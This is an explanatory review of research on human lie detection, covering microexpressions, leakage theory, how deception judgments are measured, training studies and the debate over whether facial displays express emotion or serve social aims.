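# Involuntary emotional signals and how well people detect lies

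## How tells and lie detection are defined and measured

Many people believe that liars give themselves away through signs in the face, voice or hands that an attentive observer can spot. *Reading Lies*, a review of research on nonverbal behavior and deception by Vrij, Hartwig and Granhag, traces this belief to a claim from about 900 B.C. that liars shiver and fidget. American courts still rely on it. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) cites model jury instructions to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand". Psychologists have tested the belief since at least 1941, mostly by recording people as they lie or tell the truth and asking strangers to judge which they are doing. On average, the strangers are right about 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

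In August 2018, Christopher Watts stood on the front porch of his house in Frederick, Colorado, and pleaded on television for his missing wife and two small daughters to come home. According to the CBS News report *Evil monster*, he told reporters the house felt empty without the girls watching cartoons or running to greet him at the door. Police arrested him within days. He had killed all three, and Associated Press (2019) reported that he pleaded guilty, received a life sentence and later gave investigators a full account from prison. This tactic may not be rare. *‘If you could just come forward’ (2025)*, a study of 29 televised appeals, notes that suspects unknown to the police may appeal in public to evade suspicion.

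To detect a lie from the husband's face, a viewer has to infer an emotion from his expression and then a falsehood from that emotion. Either inference can be wrong even if the other is right. If the viewer noticed a tight mouth and eyes that slid away from the camera, those could well show fear. But an innocent husband would also be afraid, for his family and perhaps for himself, since he could guess that the police would look at him first. The viewer has also never seen this man on an ordinary day and can't know whether he always looks like that. Anyone who watches the clip now knows how the story ended, which makes even his blinks look like signs of guilt.

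### Lies, cues, signals and leakage

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional philosophical definition of lying as making a statement to another person that the speaker believes is false, intending that person to believe it is true. The statement need not be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies to his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he believes is the wrong place, but the comrade turns out to be there.

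The definition also excludes much that most people would call dishonest. If a woman had a date with her ex last night and her boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week, she can mislead her boyfriend without lying by truthfully answering that her ex has been ill for a fortnight. A fake smile or a faked limp is not a lie either, because it is not a statement. For the same reason, on a strict reading, Watts's plea to his family to come home was not a lie, but any claim not to know where they were would have been.

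Some psychologists define lying more broadly. The encyclopedia cites an earlier definition by Vrij, in which a lie is any deliberate attempt, without forewarning, to create a belief that the communicator thinks is untrue. A fake smile is a lie under that definition. Levine (2014), a communication researcher, uses "deception" for the broader idea of knowingly or purposely misleading someone. The choice of definition makes little difference for most experiments, because the participants make plain false statements with the aim of being believed.

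A **cue** is any observable feature that differs, even slightly, between lies and truths, or between one inner state and another. The term **signal** is narrower and means a feature or act that exists because of its effect on those who perceive it. The biologists Maynard Smith and Harper's 2003 definition, quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, sets three conditions: the act or structure changes the behavior of other organisms, it evolved because of that effect, and it works because the receivers' response also evolved. An insect that reveals its position to a bird by shifting a leg gives the bird a cue but not a signal, because the movement did not evolve to attract birds. A hare that outruns a fox makes the fox give up, to the hare's benefit, but the hare's speed is not a signal either, because it exists for escape.

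The encyclopedia allows that the definition could be extended to learned and deliberate signals. It has to be extended to cover people, because signals such as handshakes and wedding rings did not evolve by natural selection. Biologists disagree about what signals are for. Among the rival definitions that Billings and Blumstein (2019) list, Dawkins and Krebs (1978) describe communication as shaped by selection to change the receiver's behavior to the sender's advantage, while Searcy and Nowicki (2005) describe signals as traits that selection maintains because they convey information to the receiver. The Dawkins and Krebs definition gives no particular reason to expect signals to be honest.

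A **tell**, a term from poker, is an unintended cue to a state that a person is trying to hide. The related technical term, **leakage**, comes from Ekman and Friesen's *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception* (1969), which distinguishes it from a **deception clue**. Leakage reveals the withheld information itself, while a deception clue reveals that some deception is going on but not what it conceals. One of the paper's examples is a depressed patient who wants to leave the hospital and must therefore hide signs of melancholy and feign optimism. A moment of despair on the patient's face would be leakage, while optimism that merely looks stiff would be a deception clue.

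Other authors use "leakage" for any behavior that betrays a deception, as the National Academies Press chapter *Hiding and Detecting Deception* does. The narrower sense, the escape of a concealed emotion through behavior that the person fails to control, is more useful because it separates cues to emotion from cues to lying, which are easy to confuse. Many truth-tellers are nervous. An honest job applicant may sweat through the interview, and a falsely accused suspect has good reason to be frightened. This is the main objection Vrij and colleagues raise to theories that use emotion to detect lies. They argue that such theories do not specify which emotions liars should feel and when, or why a truth-teller in the same situation would not feel them too. Bond and DePaulo also point out that people tell most everyday lies in passing, with little anxiety, guilt or shame, so there may be no emotion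 to leak.

A behavior can be a perfect cue to an emotion and still be a poor cue to lying. Suppose that every nervous person in a police station fidgets, that nobody else does, and that 60% of the liars and 60% of the truth-tellers are nervous. Fidgeting then identifies nervous people perfectly but doesn't help distinguish liars from truth-tellers. If only 50% of the truth-tellers were nervous, fidgeting would be a weak cue to lying. An officer who judged every fidgeter a liar and everyone else honest would be right about 60% of the liars and 50% of the truth-tellers, or 55% of people overall if there were equal numbers of each.

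### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with the same basic design. A researcher recruits **senders**, usually college students, and has some of them lie and others tell the truth, or has each do both. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail (2011)* describes lies about the senders' own attitudes or about something they have just witnessed or done. The National Academies Press chapter recounts an experiment in which student nurses watched a film meant to arouse either pleasant or unpleasant feelings and then described how they felt. Those in the deception condition had to hide their reaction to the unpleasant film. The researcher records the statements, and **judges** (Bond and DePaulo call them "receivers") who don't know the senders then watch, hear or read each one and decide whether it is a lie.

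In the typical study that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, 41 judges assessed 16 statements, each 52 seconds long and from a different sender. The judges could usually both see and hear the sender. They had seldom seen the sender beforehand, and only about 12% of the groups of judges had any special incentive to do well. In nearly all studies, half of the statements were lies, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

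The great advantage of this design is that the researcher knows who lied. Outside the laboratory, establishing this can require blood traces, security footage or a confession. Wright Whelan, Wagstaff and Wheatcroft (2014) used such evidence in *High Stakes Lies* to sort 32 public appeals for missing or murdered relatives into honest and deceptive ones. But laboratory lies tend to have low stakes. The experimenter often tells senders to lie, and little happens to them if nobody believes them.

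Researchers also use the recordings to compare how liars and truth-tellers behave. Trained coders count or rate the senders' behaviors, such as smiles, pauses, hand movements and glances away. Researchers usually express the difference in each behavior as **d**, the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Vrij and colleagues follow the convention that a d of 0.20 is small, 0.50 medium and 0.80 large. If a behavior follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution in both groups and d is 0.20, a randomly chosen liar will show more of it than a randomly chosen truth-teller about 56 times in 100. Researchers use these comparisons to find out whether liars behave differently, and use judges to find out whether people notice.

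A polygraph records changes in breathing, blood pressure, sweating and other bodily functions, many of which a bystander cannot see, and an examiner interprets the charts. Bond and DePaulo excluded every study in which judges had such records, brain scans or a systematic coding of the videotape. Their figures describe how well an unaided person judges a statement after hearing it once, so the accuracy of polygraphs or other instruments would neither support nor undermine them.

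### Scoring the judges

**Accuracy**, or percentage correct, is the share of statements that a judge classifies correctly. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't show whether a judge's errors come from calling truths lies or calling lies truths. Suppose three judges each hear ten truths and ten lies.

| Judge | Truths judged true | Lies judged true | Percentage correct | All statements judged true | d′ |
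| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusting | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 55% | 65% | 0.27 |
| Suspicious | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 55% | 35% | 0.27 |
| Oblivious | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 50% | 90% | 0 |

The trusting judge and the suspicious judge are equally accurate, but they would behave very differently on a jury. The trusting judge has a **truth bias**, a tendency to judge statements true more often than false. People in these experiments also have a truth bias on average, but a weaker one. The oblivious judge has an extreme truth bias and can't tell lies from truths at all.

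The last column, **d′** (pronounced "d-prime"), measures only the ability to tell them apart. The idea comes from signal detection theory, a method for separating how well someone distinguishes two things from how ready that person is to report one of them. Imagine that every statement gives the judge some impression of honesty, and that the judge says "true" whenever the impression passes a private threshold. Truths and lies each produce a bell curve of impressions, and d′ is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations. To compute it, let z(p) be the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it. Then

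d′ = z(share of truths judged true) − z(share of lies judged true).

The trusting judge's d′ is z(0.7) − z(0.6), or 0.52 − 0.25 = 0.27. The suspicious judge has the same d′ and a higher threshold. A judge with a d′ of 0 is guessing. When half of the statements are lies and the threshold is in the best place, a d′ of 1 gives about 69% correct and a d′ of 2 about 84%. Bond and DePaulo found an average d′ of 0.24 and calculated that it could yield at most 54.79% correct. They had expected d′ to show differences between studies that percentage correct missed, but the two measures were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of .988 across 207 groups of judges. So percentage correct is a fair summary of this literature, as long as half of the statements are lies.

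Outside the laboratory that condition usually fails, and accuracy then depends on the **base rate**, the share of statements that are lies. In an office where one statement in ten is a lie, the trusting judge would be right 67% of the time and the suspicious one 43%. The oblivious judge would score highest, at 82%, despite being unable to tell lies from truths.

Individual scores also need careful interpretation because luck affects them. A judge who guesses at random on 16 statements will get ten or more right about 23% of the time, so a score of 10 out of 16 is weak evidence of talent. Chance has much less effect on an average pooled over thousands of judges.

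### Two games for studying trust

Researchers who study trust also use two games from economics in which one player can gain by letting the other down. In the **prisoner's dilemma**, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. For example, both might receive $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector receives $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. If the players can talk first, they may promise to cooperate, and an observer can try to predict who will keep the promise, though a broken promise is a lie only if the speaker didn't intend to keep it when making it.

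In the **trust game**, an investor receives, say, $10 and may pass any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount passed, and the trustee then decides how much to give back. An investor who passes all $10 ends up with $15 if the trustee returns half of the $30, and with nothing if the trustee keeps it all. Researchers usually take the amount passed as a measure of trust and the share returned as a measure of trustworthiness, although an investor who is generous or enjoys gambling would also pass a lot.

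## The leakage hypothesis and microexpressions

The scientific argument for tells starts with muscles that people cannot fully control. In *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* (1872), Darwin proposed that certain movements accompany a state of mind by habit, and that a person who tries to suppress them will only partly succeed. The muscles "least under the separate control of the will" may still act, often in highly expressive ways. A child trying not to cry, for example, may stop sobbing but still have a trembling chin. Darwin added that suppressing one movement can require other slight movements, which are also expressive.

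Darwin attributed some other signs, such as trembling, to the direct action of an excited nervous system. These signs are hard to trace to a particular emotion. He wrote that fear is the most likely to make people tremble, but that great anger and joy sometimes do too. He once saw a boy shake so much with delight after shooting his first snipe that he couldn't reload his gun.

Darwin did not specify which movements people cannot control. Ekman and Friesen tried to identify them in 1969 and concluded that the face, where most people look for signs of lying, is the part of the body that liars control best.

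### Why the feet should leak more than the face

Ekman and Friesen began with how much each part of the body can express, which they called its sending capacity. The face moves quickly, can form many distinguishable patterns and is nearly always in view. Legs and feet are slow and can form few patterns, since a standing person has to stay upright. Shoes, trousers and desks also hide them. Hands fall in between.

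People watch one another's faces, comment on them and hold one another responsible for them, but they almost never ask about a foot movement. Ekman and Friesen argued that these reactions teach people to pay attention to their own faces and neglect their legs. As a result, people know a good deal about what their faces are doing and can repeat an expression on purpose, but they are barely aware of their feet. A liar can't suppress or fake a movement he doesn't notice, and he has little reason to try if he thinks nobody is looking.

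A smiling liar may be tearing at a fingernail or squeezing one leg against the other. Ekman and Friesen called such habits adaptors. These include scratching, picking and rubbing, which they thought were remnants of movements that people learned early in life to look after their bodies or manage their feelings. They expected people to control their hands to conceal things but not to fake them, because most people never learn to fake a feeling with their hands. *Nonverbal cues to deception* (2024), a mock-crime study in a Chinese sample, gives some support to the part of the theory about adaptors. It lists self-adaptors and the duration of gaze aversion among the possible indicators of lying.

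Ekman and Friesen described the face as "equipped to lie the most and leak the most." It can leak because it is so fast. An expression may begin before the person notices it and can stop it, leaving either a fragment or a complete expression that lasts only a moment. Ekman and Friesen called these "micro" displays, now called **microexpressions**, and thought that untrained observers would usually miss them, partly because a faked expression of the opposite feeling often follows. Their evidence that expert clinicians could read them at normal speed was a progress report on a research grant. Bad acting can also spoil a facial lie, for example when a smile lasts too long or a frown is too severe.

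Ekman and Friesen restricted the theory to lies that matter to at least one of the people involved. They thought the hardest lie to carry off is a murderer's testimony that he is innocent, because he has to deceive the jurors while trying to work out what they believe, and they can concentrate on watching him. They still expected exceptions, including actors, skilled courtroom lawyers and successful used-car salesmen. They also predicted that the theory might undermine itself. If hands and feet leak because people ignore them, a liar who has read about this can start paying attention to them, and Ekman and Friesen thought the leaks would be fairly easy to stop.

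Ekman and Friesen's evidence in 1969 was thin. They had films of 120 interviews with 40 psychiatric patients, but could be certain that a patient was deceiving, and about what, in only three. They showed each film without sound to two groups of viewers, who ticked adjectives to describe the person. One group saw only the head and the other only the body from the neck down. One patient, who had acute schizophrenia, was denying that she was still ill. Among viewers of her head, 81% ticked "friendly", compared with 25% of those who saw her body. The body group ticked "confused" more often (53% against 33%).

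Results for another patient, who was hiding agitation and depression, were more mixed. 89% of the viewers who saw only her head still ticked "anxious". Ekman and Friesen attributed this to the end of the film, where she gave up pretending and cried. They acknowledged that they had not compared micro displays with ordinary expressions, and had not shown that the viewers' impressions came from movements of the hands and feet. They also had no film of a patient who was truly well, so they could not tell whether viewers would have thought a healthy woman's body looked tense too.

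### Two pathways to one face

The psychotherapy researchers Haggard and Isaacs had described microexpressions three years before Ekman and Friesen. They ran films of therapy sessions forward and backward at different speeds and saw that a patient's face would occasionally go from a smile to a grimace and back within three to five frames, or an eighth to a fifth of a second. They couldn't see this at normal speed. Matsumoto and Hwang (2018) recount this history in *Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent* and give the standard explanation of how microexpressions could happen. One area of the brain controls voluntary facial movements and another controls spontaneous ones. When someone tries to hide an emotion, the two areas compete for control of the face, and the spontaneous expression sometimes appears for an instant.

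This explains why a leak would be brief, but not why it would indicate a lie, since an honest witness trying not to cry in court has the same conflict. Matsumoto and Hwang also doubt that the line between voluntary and involuntary expressions is sharp. They think people practice ordinary expressions so thoroughly while growing up that the expressions appear without awareness, and they know of no evidence for a duration below which an expression must be involuntary.

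Popular books usually say that microexpressions last between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second. Matsumoto and Hwang call these limits arbitrary because nobody had published a study that provoked emotions in people, had them hide those emotions and timed the expressions that appeared. The lower limit is especially odd because Ekman and Friesen's original films ran at 24 frames per second, so a single frame lasted slightly longer than 1/25 of a second.

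### The emotions of lying

For the face to reveal a lie, the liar must also be feeling something. He may be hiding an emotion about the subject of the lie, like the patient who pretended not to be depressed, or reacting to the lying itself. Ekman and Friesen named guilt, shame and anxiety about being discovered as such reactions, and pointed out that they make lying harder because the liar must conceal them as well as the original secret. Later accounts add pleasure. The tutorial in *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training* (2019), a trial with older adults, taught participants to look for fear of getting caught, shame at lying and "duping delight", the enjoyment of fooling someone.

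Burgoon (2018), in *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar*, accepts that liars can feel all of these emotions but argues that an emotion need not produce the expected facial expression. In an experiment with a frightening scene from *The Shining*, none of the 11 viewers who reported surprise showed the standard expression of surprise. Researchers also disagree about whether faces display emotions in any regular way.

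Ekman warned against mistaking an honest person's fear for a liar's. He called this the Othello error, after Shakespeare's character, who takes his innocent wife's distress as proof that she is unfaithful. According to Scientific American's *Humans Are Pretty Lousy Lie Detectors*, Ekman treats a mismatched expression as a sign that something might be off, not as proof of a lie, and wants repeated and varied clues before anyone draws a conclusion.

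Repeated signals can also mislead. An innocent man who is terrified throughout an interrogation may show a dozen signs of fear on his face, all with the same cause. An interrogator who counts them as separate pieces of evidence will become very confident in the wrong conclusion.

### Counting microexpressions

Microexpressions were famous for decades before anyone counted them in people who were lying. In *Reading Between the Lies*, Porter and ten Brinke (2008) showed participants disgusting, sad, frightening, happy and neutral images. Participants either reacted genuinely to each image or simulated an emotion they did not feel, neutralized one they did feel or masked it with a different one. The researchers then examined 697 expressions frame by frame, a total of 104,550 frames, or five seconds of video per expression.

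All the participants at least once showed an emotion inconsistent with the one they were supposed to display, and they did so more often when masking a feeling than when expressing a genuine one. That supports the general idea of leakage held by Darwin and by Ekman and Friesen. The leaks, however, lasted too long to count as microexpressions. True microexpressions occurred in only 2% of the expressions and about 22% of the participants, always in just the upper or lower half of the face. According to Scientific American, some of them appeared when people were not hiding anything. Untrained observers did only slightly better than chance.

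Every participant leaked at least once, but this finding is of limited use for detecting lies. All of them gave both genuine and deceptive expressions, so having leaked at least once doesn't distinguish liars from honest people.

Later work by the same group, which Matsumoto and Hwang summarize, gave similar results. Microexpressions appeared in fewer than a fifth of the accounts in which people expressed real or feigned remorse, and did not distinguish real remorse from feigned. When the group varied the strength of the concealed emotion, strong emotions were harder to hide, but microexpressions still did not distinguish deceptive people from truthful ones. Burgoon reports that in televised appeals by relatives of missing people, deceptive pleaders showed six microexpressions and genuine ones showed eight.

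Matsumoto and Hwang suspected that the definition was too strict. Earlier research had found that unconcealed expressions last at least half a second, so they counted anything shorter as a microexpression. They told 77 people either to steal a $100 check or to look at it and leave it, and to convince every interviewer of their innocence. Participants could earn up to $80 extra if they succeeded, but if they failed they got no bonus and had to spend another hour on a questionnaire. Before any theft took place, a uniformed actor questioned them at a mock security checkpoint, and two expert coders recorded the participants' expressions of anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness during the questioning.

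The table shows the number of people who showed at least one such negative expression, calculated from the published percentages for 76 of the participants. The last column shows the share of people a judge would classify correctly by calling everyone with such an expression a liar and everyone else honest.

| Duration of expression | Truth-tellers (of 36) | Liars (of 40) | Correctly classified |
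| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.20 s | 0 | 1 | 49% |
| Up to 0.30 s | 0 | 4 | 53% |
| Up to 0.40 s | 0 | 12 | 63% |
| Up to 0.50 s | 3 | 19 | 68% |
| Up to 1 s | 10 | 33 | 78% |
| 0.50 to 6 s | 14 | 33 | 72% |
| 1 to 6 s | 7 | 15 | 58% |

On the traditional definition, there was one microexpression among the 40 liars in Matsumoto and Hwang's experiment. With a cutoff of 0.40 seconds, the rule classifies no truth-tellers as liars, but it misses 28 of the 40 liars. Longer cutoffs give better results, and they conclude that microexpressions can distinguish truth from lies.

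The longer cutoffs may no longer isolate microexpressions. Ekman and Friesen wrote in 1969 that ordinary expressions, which anyone can see and label, often last about half a second. Classifying people by expressions that lasted between half a second and six seconds was also more accurate than classifying them by the short ones (72% against 68%). The simplest reading is that these liars looked unhappy more often than the truth-tellers, mostly for less than a second, which does not require a special class of fleeting expressions. Matsumoto and Hwang favor the explanation that liars were hiding their feelings and truth-tellers were not, but they did not measure concealment.

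The 78% is also the best result from a series of cutoffs that the researchers tried on the same 76 people after the main analysis, so a new sample would probably give a lower figure. Calling everyone a liar would have been right 53% of the time. Matsumoto and Hwang describe the study as exploratory, warn that adding the negative emotions together can inflate the difference between the groups, and ask for a larger replication with hypotheses registered in advance. Both list an affiliation with Humintell, a company that sells training in reading expressions.

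The participants also rated their own emotions before and after the session. Guilt, fear and embarrassment rose in the liars and fell in the truth-tellers, roughly as the theory predicts, although the liars had been through the theft and two more interviews by the second rating. The results gave less support for duping delight. Amusement rose in both groups, and the liars showed no more happiness than the truth-tellers in facial expressions of any duration.

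Ekman has claimed much more than this. Scientific American reports that, according to his book *Telling Lies*, lies can be told from truth in laboratory experiments with more than 80% accuracy from facial expression alone, and with 90% accuracy when body movements, voice and language are also analyzed. In the article, Maria Hartwig, who co-wrote *Reading Lies*, calls such claims "simply implausible". The article also says that Ekman has apparently published no study that confirms them.

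Burgoon doesn't deny that people leak. She cites a mock-crime experiment by Hurley and Frank in which liars could not keep their eyebrows and the corners of their lips completely still, even when told to. She objects to the long chain of assumptions between a lie and a useful microexpression. The lie has to cause a negative emotion, which has to appear on the face in a form that the liar can't control. This has to happen often enough for someone to see it, and less often in honest people. She thinks several of these assumptions fail, and that microexpressions are so rare that an observer who waits for them will miss most lies.

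Burgoon proposes almost the reverse of leakage. She thinks liars facing high stakes tend to go rigid, either because they try too hard to appear calm or because they freeze. Pentland and colleagues tested this with a concealed information test, which looks for reactions to details that only a guilty person would recognize. Guilty participants' faces varied less than innocent ones' when those details appeared, and in a second experiment this was true of eight of the ten facial movements that software measured. Burgoon helped develop the theory behind this prediction, so she is not a neutral party either, and she says the cause of the stiffness is still an open question. An innocent person who is afraid of saying the wrong thing might also sit very still.

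### Training people to see them

Ekman developed a computer program, the Micro Expression Training Tool, to teach people to recognize these flashes. It shows a photograph of a neutral face, replaces it for a tenth of a second with an expression of one of seven emotions, and then returns to the neutral face. The user picks the emotion. On its sales page for the *Micro Expressions Training Tool*, the Paul Ekman Group recommends the course, which takes about 75 minutes, to people who must "detect deception", such as police and security personnel. *Training Emotion Recognition Accuracy* (2021) notes that few peer-reviewed studies of the tool exist despite its wide commercial use.

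People who train to spot microexpressions do get better at the exercise. To test whether they also get better at catching liars, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 90 people to the real training, a bogus course or no training, then asked each to judge five videos of people who were lying or telling the truth. The trained group did no better than the other two, and overall accuracy was slightly below chance. If the groups were equal in size, each made only about 150 judgments, so the experiment could have missed a gain of a few percentage points, though it had a good chance of detecting a large one.

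In *Veracity judgement, not accuracy*, Zloteanu, Bull and colleagues (2020) first tested whether people who are good at reading microexpressions are better at detecting lies. Forty-one participants took the test from Ekman's program and named the emotion correctly 65% of the time, where guessing would give 14%. They also judged 20 short videos of people describing holidays, half of them invented, and were right 55% of the time. The correlation between the two skills was practically zero (.002), though with so few participants the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between −.31 and .31. Participants who scored higher on empathy were somewhat worse at spotting the lies.

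A defender of the theory could reply that nobody feels much guilt or fear over an invented holiday, so there was nothing to leak. A second experiment partly addresses this objection. In it, 106 people received real training, no training or a sham course that used only neutral faces. They then judged the holiday videos and another set, in which people described a film they had watched. The film showed either a surgical operation or a Hawaiian landscape, and some speakers pretended to have seen the other one. The speakers could win £10 for fooling people. The hardest lies to judge came from speakers who had watched the landscape and pretended to be upset, which fits the idea that real emotion gives observers useful cues. But training made no difference to judgments of either set.

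A plausible reason for this failure is that the program drills people on complete expressions lasting a tenth of a second, while the microexpressions that Porter and ten Brinke recorded were incomplete and very rare. The leaks that they found in everyone were longer and did not match any single standard expression. Zloteanu and colleagues mention a few earlier studies, including one by Frank and Ekman in 1997, in which teaching people about emotional expressions improved their lie detection, but they describe such results as rare and limited to certain types of lie.

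Governments adopted the idea anyway. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers at American airports, spent heavily on a program that trained officers to look for nonverbal signs, including microexpressions. Burgoon cites testimony to Congress that 0.6% of 61,000 referrals of passengers to law enforcement in 2011 and 2012 led to an arrest. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many arrests random selection would have produced, and officers also looked for other behaviors.

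Since then, much of the interest has moved to software, often without a new test of the underlying claim. *Multimodal Behavioral Sensors for Lie Detection* (2025) repeats that microexpressions escape conscious suppression, but concedes that the datasets for training software to recognize them are small and lack diversity. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (2024) criticizes a system for detecting lies in remote job interviews whose high accuracy came from a study of four people. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) still states that microexpressions are usually more informative than longer expressions, the opposite of what happened at Matsumoto and Hwang's checkpoint. Cameras can catch expressions lasting a fifth of a second, which human observers can miss, but 39 of the 40 liars at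 that checkpoint showed no negative expression that short.

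## Whether facial displays reveal emotion or serve social aims

The leakage hypothesis assumes that each emotion has its own facial expression, which appears unless the person stops it. Psychologists call this idea **basic emotion theory**, and most specialists accept some form of it. In *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence*, the psychologists Crivelli and Fridlund cite a poll of hundreds of prominent emotion researchers in which 80% agreed that certain facial displays are universal expressions of emotion. Crivelli and Fridlund disagree. They think people use their faces to influence one another, and that there is no true expression underneath a managed one. If they are right, someone who searches a suspect's face for a hidden emotion misunderstands what faces do.

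### Two theories of the face

Paul Ekman developed the best-known version of basic emotion theory in the early 1970s, drawing on the ideas of his mentor, the psychologist Silvan Tomkins. Crivelli and Fridlund's *Inside-Out*, a critical history of the theory, describes its main premises, which amount to these:

1. Humans have inherited a small number of distinct emotions. Ekman's original list was happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust.
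2. Each emotion automatically sets off its own pattern of facial movement, such as a scowl for anger or a wide-eyed gasp for fear.
3. People everywhere make these expressions and recognize them in others.
4. Cultures also teach **display rules**, conventions about which emotions people may show and to whom. People follow them by weakening an expression, hiding it or covering it with a different one.

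Display rules explain why pure expressions are rare in daily life. They also explain leakage, because people don't always manage to follow the rules. In Ekman's original account, people who are alone have no rules to follow, so their faces should show what they feel.

Fridlund (2015), in *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later*, recalls that he started out as a believer in this theory and wrote papers with Ekman. He changed his mind largely because of research on animals. In the 1950s, the zoologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen had treated animal displays as something like a tripwire alarm, which goes off whenever the right trigger appears. Later biologists found that animals use their displays much more flexibly. They also reasoned that an animal that kept sending signals to its own cost would not survive for long. Fridlund thought that the same should be true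 of human faces, and called his alternative the **behavioral ecology view**. Patterson, Crivelli and Fridlund (2023), in *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, set out its main claims:

1. A facial display influences whoever sees it by indicating what the displayer is likely to do next. A smile invites play or friendship, for example, and a scowl presses the other person to back down.
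2. The display need not match any particular feeling. People may make a sad face to get comfort when they are hurt, relieved or offended.
3. People who are physically alone often still address someone, such as a god, an absent friend or a computer that has just crashed.
4. Biology and culture can each make displays similar or different across societies, so a display that appears everywhere is not necessarily inborn.

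Crivelli and Fridlund object to using emotion as an explanation when researchers can't agree on what an emotion is, though they don't deny that people have feelings. They cite a count that found 92 definitions of emotion in English-language psychology papers alone.

Suppose a woman loses a promotion to a colleague. She smiles and congratulates him, but for an instant her brow drops into a scowl. Ekman would say that losing made her angry, that the rule about being a good loser led her to cover the anger with a smile, and that the scowl appeared before she could stop it. Fridlund would say that the smile signals that she will accept the result and wants to stay on good terms, while the scowl signals that she is also inclined to fight it. In his view, both expressions are signals to her colleague, and the scowl is no more genuine than the smile.

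The two theories also predict different expressions when she is alone in her car. Ekman's original theory implies that the scowl should come out freely, since she no longer has to hide it. On Fridlund's view, her expression depends on whom she has in mind. She might glare as she rehearses an argument with her rival, or look miserable as she imagines the sympathy she will get at home.

### Matching faces to words and motives

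Basic emotion theory became famous through studies of how people read faces. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Ekman and another psychologist, Carroll Izard, showed people in many cultures photographs of posed expressions and asked them to match the photographs to emotion words or short stories. Some of Ekman's participants belonged to small, isolated societies such as the Fore of Papua New Guinea. People did better than chance, and Ekman concluded that the expressions were universal.

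Crivelli and Fridlund put the overall rate of correct matches between faces and emotion words at about 50%. Guessing among six options would give 17%, so this is good evidence that people share some understanding of faces, but they still disagree a great deal. Crivelli and Fridlund point out that about 90% of people are right-handed and nobody calls right-handedness universal. Some defenders of the theory have proposed a stricter standard of at least 70% agreement. In these studies, researchers chose both the faces and the words, and people who pick from a short list can agree more than if they had to describe the face themselves.

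Even if people agreed perfectly on which emotion each face shows, that would not settle whether the faces reveal emotion or serve social aims. Fridlund cites a 1999 study in which people matched the standard photographs to descriptions such as "back off or I'll attack" as readily as to words such as "anger".

Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016), in *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, compared emotional and social descriptions of faces in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, whose people live by farming and fishing and have little contact with the West. They showed six faces to 72 young people aged 9 to 15. They asked half to point to the person who felt a certain emotion, and the other half to point to the person with a certain social aim, such as making a threat. Participants could also answer that no face fitted or that they didn't know. The table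 shows how many chose the face each theory predicts.

| Face | Expected emotion | Chose this face | Expected social aim | Chose this face |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smiling | Happiness | 100% | Social invitation | 67% |
| Pouting | Sadness | 53% | Asking for help or protection | 17% |
| Gasping | Fear | 39% | Submission | 11% |
| Nose scrunching | Disgust | 22% | Rejection | 56% |
| Scowling | Anger | 6% | Threat | 6% |

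Apart from the smile, neither set of expectations matched the results well. The gasping face was the biggest surprise. When asked for an angry person, 56% of participants pointed to it, and 69% did when asked for someone making a threat.

The researchers then ran a second study with 58 Trobriand teenagers and 58 Spanish ones. They used a short story about an attack, which avoids the problem of translating emotion words, and asked which of four faces belonged to the attacker. Among the Trobrianders, 78% chose the gasping face and only 16% chose the scowl. Among the Spaniards, the scowl was the most common choice, at 47%.

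Ekman said in 2017 that his theory would be wrong if most people in one country saw an expression as anger and most people in another saw it as fear, and that this had never happened. Patterson and colleagues reply that it happened in the Trobriand Islands, where 56% of participants picked the gasping face for anger and 39% picked it for fear. This comes close to meeting Ekman's test, but participants were given a word and chose a face to match it, so they could choose the same face for both emotions.

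Suttie (2017), in *The Universality Of Emotion Recognition*, asked two defenders of universality, Disa Sauter and Jessica Tracy, about the finding that Trobrianders use the gasping face as a threat. Sauter pointed out that it conflicts with a companion study, *Reading emotions from faces in two indigenous societies* (Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues, 2016), in which Trobriand children matched that face to fear more often than to any other emotion. Both warned that children can have trouble with such tasks. Tracy suspected a mistake or misunderstanding, and said that if the result was real, she would want to know how the Trobrianders came to use a universal expression of fear as a threat.

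A simple misunderstanding seems unlikely, because participants identified the gasping face as a threat under two different methods and on several islands. Crivelli and Fridlund add that Trobriand carvings more than a century old show flying witches threatening villagers with the same face, and that observers have recorded it as a threat in several other small societies. Tracy's other suggestion, that people in some cultures have given an old expression a new use, is harder to rule out. It is consistent with the claim that the expression began as a sign of fear, but an observer in the Trobriand Islands who assumed it still signaled fear would mistake an attacker for a frightened man.

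The finding also poses a problem for the behavioral ecology view, which lists deflecting an attack by submitting or retreating as a typical use of the gasping face. Crivelli and Fridlund reasonably say that the use of any display depends on the people and the situation, but that explanation would have fit whatever the Trobrianders had chosen.

### Smiling for an audience

If facial displays serve social aims, they should change with the audience even when people's feelings stay the same. Crivelli and Fridlund describe an observational study of bowlers, who smiled when they turned to face their friends and not when they made a strike. In a later study of judo fighters, roughly 20% of the winners of medal matches showed the expected happy smile, and they did so when they engaged with the audience.

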